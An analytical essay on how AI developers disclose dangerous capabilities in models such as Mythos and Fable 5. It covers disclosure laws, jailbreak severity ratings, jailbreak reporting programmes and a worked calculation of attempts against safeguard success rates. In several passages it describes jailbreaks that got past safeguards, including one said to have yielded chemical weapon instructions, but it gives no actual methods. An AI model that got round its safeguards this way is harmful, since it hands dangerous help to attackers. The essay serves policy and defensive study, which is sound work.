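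Anthropic made its announcement about Mythos in April, but the rise in attacks began in September, so the timing doesn't fit a simple story in which the label set them off. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that as late as November 3, companies were fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Perhaps the reports of attacks reached the agency over the next three weeks. The two statements may also be about different things, since the later one concerned old weaknesses, not the flaws that AI had newly uncovered. The publicity could have had a delayed effect if it taught criminals that AI was worth trying and they then needed months to get the tools working. But cheaper models and ready-made frameworks explain the rise even if the label had no effect.

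Many of these attackers probably never considered Fable 5, so it would also be wrong to call all of this displacement. They took the cheapest tool that worked, and would have done the same if no developer had issued a warning.

Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. The fraud worked because demand for cheap access to Claude was strong, though there is no sign that the danger labels created that demand.

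### Are danger labels advertising?

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Critics had accused OpenAI of much the same thing over GPT-2. Calling a model dangerous can help sell it by implying that it is more powerful than its rivals, and restricting access makes that hard to check. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who suspected that Mythos was overhyped, since Anthropic was praising a model that outsiders couldn't evaluate. The sceptic also wanted to know how much of the work humans had done.

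OpenAI answered in 2019 that researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish, and that it was better to experiment with them early. Anthropic can point out that it kept its best model off general sale for two months and committed up to $100 million in free use to partners who would secure important software. That is a lot to spend on a bluff, although companies spend similar sums on advertising. Altman's own company, OpenAI, put a similar label on Astra four months later, so either it had also taken up fear-based marketing or a developer can have an honest reason to issue this kind of warning.

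Outside tests are better evidence than either company's motives. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute called the model a step up from earlier leading models. It improved most on simulated attacks with several stages. But as Quinn reported, the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

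*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, is the most thorough review. It distinguishes finding a flaw in a program from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. The announcement had mentioned these two skills together. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index and tracked its rise since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

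Some sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos and had caused no disaster. Epoch found that the two models had seemed equal partly because several testers had used an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, and not the stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners. Many of the tests were also too easy for both models to show a difference.

The evidence on finding flaws was much weaker. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's partners had just received up to $100 million worth of free use, and they might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on an older model. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that experts had already checked many times. Epoch concluded that the model's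 abilities "aren't just 'hype'", with a clear advance in writing exploits and an uncertain one in finding flaws.

So the warning was largely justified on one of the two skills and possibly overstated on the other. Even an accurate warning could advertise the model, because companies that buy security software and criminals who want to break into those companies both look for the model that is best at hacking, and both could learn from the announcement which one it was.

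Doubts about a label can also affect the number of attempts. Someone who thinks a warning is exaggerated has less reason to fear the model or want it, but may try to get past the safeguards to prove the point. If the attempt produces only what a search engine would have found, as Anthropic said of the public claim about Fable 5, the developer will say that the safeguards worked, while the sceptic will say that the model never had the dangerous capability.

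## How developers can word, time and limit their warnings

The largest companies can no longer lawfully stay silent about their models' dangers, even to avoid accusations of fear-based marketing. They can still decide how much detail to give, how to phrase their warnings, when to publish them and whom to tell first.

### What developers must publish

*California SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a safety framework that explains how it defines its capability thresholds. By the day it releases a new model of this size, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can include these summaries in a system card.

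The company may redact details to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

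These duties have gaps. California's law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A company therefore might not have to report that its model is very good at helping human hackers. Companies send assessments of models they use only internally to a state office in confidence. The law did not require OpenAI to warn the public about Astra almost four weeks before releasing it.

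The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has nearly the same rules on publication and redaction as California's law. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. Neither state requires developers to publish the number of elicitation attempts. A jailbreak would normally count as a critical safety incident only if it led to harm on a catastrophic scale.

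The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety chapter for the few companies with the most advanced models. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Signing is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers since August 2, 2026. Signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

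These rules require a company to publish the finding, but none requires a press release. A dry paragraph deep in a system card is enough, so the company can largely choose how prominent to make the finding.

### The benefits of a warning

The dry paragraph would always be the better choice if only the number of attempts mattered, but a warning also has to be noticed to help anyone prepare. A hospital can upgrade its old software sooner if it learns that models have become good at finding flaws in such software. Companies that make DNA to order can check their customers more carefully if they hear that models now give novices useful help with biology. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum expects developers to weigh what a model offers defenders, because many cyber abilities help both attackers and defenders. The forum is an industry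 body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Publication also lets outsiders check a company's claims. Evaluation results vary with the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the user's skill, and a safe test can't fully reproduce an advanced laboratory or a classified network. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* therefore recommends that developers state the limits of their tests along with the scores. If a company reports only that its model gave no significant help, readers can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the test was too weak to reveal it.

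The public can hold a developer to a promise only if it knows what the developer promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers, found that five large companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Because these frameworks were public, the index could also point out that they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Three new versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. The company keeps old versions online with the changes marked, so anyone can check whether it loosened a threshold shortly before one of its models would have crossed it.

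These benefits are hard to measure, whereas a developer can count suspicious requests every hour. That could bias the developer towards saying too little, especially as a frank statement may also drive away customers or help someone sue the company.

### How much detail to give

The least a developer can disclose is the domain, for example by announcing that a model raises cybersecurity concerns. This gives both would-be attackers and defenders almost nothing to work with. Judging by the experiments with unmarked pens, a vague warning may also arouse more curiosity than a precise one.

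When a developer names the capability threshold that its model crossed, regulators can see which safeguards the company has promised to apply, and people can compare the statement with the company's written policy. But a group without specialists may also learn that it no longer needs them. Large developers often have to reveal this much anyway, since the American laws require them to publish summaries of their assessment results.

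Example tasks are more useful, particularly in cybersecurity. In July 2026, Anthropic published a list of the tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block. The company prohibits work such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use" work, such as developing exploits, because both security professionals and criminals do it and the company can't yet reliably tell them apart. It intends to allow debugging and installing patches. A programmer who reads the list can see why the model refused a request and whether the refusal was probably a mistake. Criminals already know that ransomware is harmful, so they learn little from seeing it listed. They do learn which tasks worry the company less, but other tools can already do most of those.

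A similar list for biology would be more dangerous. If a developer named the laboratory step at which novices usually fail but the model helps them succeed, a group with little money would know where to spend it, while few other readers could use the list to protect themselves.

The fullest disclosure includes the methods evaluators used to elicit the capability, such as prompts, tools and number of tries. Other researchers need these to repeat the test. But a method that works on the released model is the AI equivalent of exploit code, and attacks on software tend to come earlier when exploit code appears earlier. A developer can share the methods in confidence with government testers and outside evaluators, and let them publish whether they got the same result.

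Official guidance on biological evaluations leaves most decisions about wording, timing and limiting warnings to developers. California and New York allow redactions for public safety but do not specify which details are too dangerous to publish, and the Singapore Consensus warns only that methods of eliciting dangerous capabilities may be sensitive. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes a more specific rule for jailbreaks. Full prompts and harmful outputs would stay secret, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a deadline had passed.

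The same division between what to publish and what to withhold would suit biological evaluations. A developer could publish who took part, what the comparison group used, and how much better participants did with the model. To use invented figures, it might report that novices with the model completed 60% of a task correctly, compared with 35% for novices who had only a search engine. A regulator could learn a lot about the size of the effect from such figures. The developer would withhold the name of the pathogen, the test questions and the model's answers.

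The American laws require companies to say when they have redacted something, so a sudden redaction can act as a danger label, just as a sudden silence can. A company can avoid this by removing the same categories of detail from every report, including reports on models that turned out to be harmless.

### Informing and forbidding

Bushman's television experiments suggest that labels should describe content rather than advise people to avoid it. A developer following this approach would state what the model can do, which requests its safeguards block, and how legitimate users can apply for wider access, without telling the public to stay away.

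Developers have good reasons to forbid some things explicitly: they can hardly ban people fairly for breaking an unstated rule, and some casual users may give up once they know they could lose their account. The rules belong in the terms of use, and a refusal can mention the relevant one. Developers don't need to publicise them to people without accounts.

Journalists may add provocative wording even if the developer avoids it, as Fortune did in its picture caption about Fable 5. A developer can make this less likely by giving reporters a concrete description to use instead, but it can't control the headline.

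Developers will find it harder to decide what to say about the strength of their safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks and that it expected people to find many minor ones in Fable 5. Laurin's experiments suggest that admitting this would increase attempts, because people resist a restriction more when it might not hold. But claiming that nobody can get past the safeguards would invite anyone who enjoys a challenge to try. A company that made this claim without good grounds could also break the rules on misleading statements, and the first successful jailbreak would make its other warnings harder to believe.

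A company could instead explain how little most jailbreaks achieve. Anthropic partly did this when it compared the Amazon researchers' results with what weaker models could do. Someone who hopes to use the model for an attack has less reason to try a jailbreak if they could get the same help elsewhere. This won't discourage people who only want to beat the safeguard. Nobody has yet tested any of these wordings on users.

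Statistics about blocked requests help outsiders judge whether the safeguards work, but a headline figure of thousands of attempts can make misuse look normal. Developers could put the figures in a technical report and explain how many of the blocked requests were automated tests or harmless.

### Before or after the safeguards are ready

The best time to announce a dangerous capability depends mainly on whether people can already use the model. If they can't, nobody can respond to an early warning by attacking the model through normal access. The main risks are that would-be attackers learn what is coming, and that some may try to get unauthorised access or turn to models that are already available.

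Defenders gain time in return, though not always enough. OpenAI warned about Astra 27 days before its release, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 63 days before it put Fable 5 on general sale. Project Zero recorded that software companies took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021. If they still worked at that pace, many would have needed more than 27 days but less than 63. They can probably work faster now that AI helps them write patches, but their customers still have to install them.

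Sometimes a developer discovers that a model already on sale can do more than anybody thought. Announcing this immediately would be like publishing a software flaw before there is a patch. It is usually better to tighten the safeguards first and announce the capability the day they take effect. The company needs a deadline, because otherwise it could cite unfinished safeguards to stay silent indefinitely. California law may not set one in this case, because it requires a new report only when a company releases a new or substantially modified model.

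Delaying a warning makes less sense if attackers have already found the capability, since silence would then mainly keep defenders from learning about it. It also makes little sense if people can download the model's weights, because the developer can't add safeguards to copies that other people control.

A simple calculation shows how much safeguards have to improve to make up for an increase in attempts:

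expected successes = malicious attempts × success rate

Suppose people who want to do harm make 200 attempts a month and 1% succeed. The developer then publishes a danger label and improves its safeguards at the same time. Attempts double to 400, and the success rate falls to 0.4%. The table compares this case with others, using invented numbers throughout.

| | Malicious attempts | Success rate | Expected successes |
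|---|---|---|---|
| Before the label | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Label and better safeguards | 400 | 0.4% | 1.6 |
| Label, same safeguards | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| Label draws only the curious, better safeguards | 200 | 0.4% | 0.8 |
| Label draws only the curious, same safeguards | 200 | 1% | 2 |

The break-even success rate is 2 ÷ 400, or 0.5%. If the new safeguards let through less than 0.5% of malicious attempts, fewer will succeed than before, even though the number of malicious attempts has doubled. If the safeguards don't improve, successes will double too. If all the additional attempts come from curious people, total attempts will double but malicious successes won't increase.

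The label may still have done harm, even though the expected number of malicious successes fell from 2 to 1.6. If the developer had introduced the same safeguards without publicity, it would have expected only 0.8, so the label doubled the number. To compensate, the warning would have to help defenders halve the average harm per success. That might be realistic for cyberattacks on companies that install patches promptly, but it is much less realistic for a biological weapon.

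The average can also be misleading if a single success would be a disaster. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in the month falls only slightly, from 87% before the label to 80% after it. With the better safeguards and no additional malicious attempts, it would be 55%. For the most dangerous capabilities, the success rate would have to be far below the break-even point for the calculation to be very reassuring.

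### Telling the public or only defenders

A company can tell governments and vetted defenders about a capability without telling the public. This gives the people best able to act a head start and limits how many would-be attackers hear of it. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, rapid notice of significant jailbreaks, and its reports on misuse before publication. A company can also show officials details that would be unsafe to publish in a system card, such as the prompts in a biological evaluation.

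The disadvantage is that someone has to choose who counts as a defender. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners that got Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Smaller banks use some of the same software and depended on the partners to tell them about its flaws. JPMorganChase could not formally pass on what it learned until Anthropic made an exception to its confidentiality terms (American Banker, *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*). Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, said that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

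Private warnings can also leak to the public, which makes the company look as if it had something to hide. Outsiders cannot check a claim that only a few partners have seen. A government might overreact to a private report or ignore it, and voters would have no way of knowing.

For cybersecurity, the best compromise is probably to give vetted defenders the technical details and publish a plain summary at the same time or soon afterwards. Thousands of organisations need to know to update their systems, and no list of partners could include them all. In biology, far fewer people can act on a warning, mainly those at health agencies, laboratories and DNA manufacturers. A developer can reach most of them directly, so it has less reason to publicise the danger beyond what the law requires.

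### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Developers also have to decide what to say when somebody gets past their safeguards. "Claude has been jailbroken" could mean that a user got help with a routine task or that a criminal can now attack power stations. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, is intended to distinguish such cases. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

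The level depends on scores for four things:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different attacks or targets it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill a person needs to turn the method into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the method.

The evaluator adds the scores to find the level, except that a capability gain of zero always means CJS-0. The evaluator can't lower the final level but can raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or will take a long time to fix.

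Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find this flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now rate CJS-0, because every scanner can detect the flaw. By this logic, Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would also have rated very low, since weaker models could do the same. The company and the government might have had a calmer discussion if they had agreed on the scale beforehand and officials had trusted the company's tests of the other models.

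A jailbreak's rating can rise as soon as a researcher posts it online, even though the model hasn't changed, because widely available methods score higher. The higher rating reflects the real danger, since more people can now use the method. Scoring this way also gives the researcher a reason to report privately and the developer a reason to fix the problem before the method becomes public. But a developer could ignore a private report, wait until the frustrated researcher published the method, and then blame the researcher for the higher rating.

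A public rating could backfire by giving people who attack models for status an official measure of their success, with CJS-4 as the top score. But a low rating would counter an exaggerated claim more effectively than a company's general assurance that nothing serious had happened, though only if the public trusted whoever did the rating.

Anthropic's draft covers only cybersecurity, and the industry hasn't settled on it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system similar to CVSS, the usual scale for the severity of software flaws. Its criteria, like those in Anthropic's draft, include a jailbreak's capability gain, scope and ease of use.

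### Where to report a jailbreak

Reporting a jailbreak privately can keep a curious user's discovery from helping malicious users. In the break-even example, 200 malicious attempts with a 0.4% success rate produced 0.8 expected successes. Suppose one of the curious users posts a jailbreak that raises the malicious success rate to 4% until the developer blocks it. If the jailbreak works for half the month, expected successes rise to 4.4, more than twice the number before the label. If the developer blocks it after three days, the number is about 1.5. If the user reports it privately and nobody else finds it, the number stays at 0.8.

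Whether people report jailbreaks privately depends partly on the terms companies set. Barton-Cooper, who has reported jailbreaks, and Gleave, whose organisation tests models for several developers, compared the companies' reporting programmes in August 2026. Some of the programmes require a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids participants to reveal what they find.

| Developer and subject | Who can report | What they can say afterwards |
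|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone, without payment | No NDA; they can publish once they have agreed the timing, and tell other affected companies |
| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Accepted participants, for a bounty | An NDA covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed, unless it consents |
| OpenAI, the same four weapon types | Accepted participants, for a bounty | An NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
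| Google | Any user, through buttons in the product | No way to describe the method or follow the report |

OpenAI and Google both publish safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute gave each a C+ for how it assesses risks, but they treat outsiders who find jailbreaks differently. OpenAI pays selected researchers and keeps their findings secret. Google excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Fixing the underlying weakness may require such efforts, but Anthropic blocked the Amazon researchers' technique almost completely in less than three weeks.

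Google's approach gives well-meaning researchers no good place to report a serious discovery. OpenAI's approach does, but a researcher who finds a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many people who dislike both options post their jailbreaks on the social network X, which is the worst result for safety. They don't say how many of these people would have reported privately on better terms, and some surely post for the attention.

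Ignoring a report can have the same effect as having no channel for reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may fear a written record of a danger because it could later be used to sue them for negligence.

Secrecy is easier to justify for biological jailbreaks than for cyber ones. But an NDA could keep the prompts and outputs secret permanently while letting researchers disclose some facts after a fix. They could reveal that they had found a serious jailbreak and how long the company took to block it. The researchers would get some credit, and the public could see whether the safeguards were as strong as the company claimed.

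Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, rate them, warn every affected company and the relevant governments, and set a deadline for publication. CERT's coordination centre has done much of this for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT's process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers don't have to respond to the reports.
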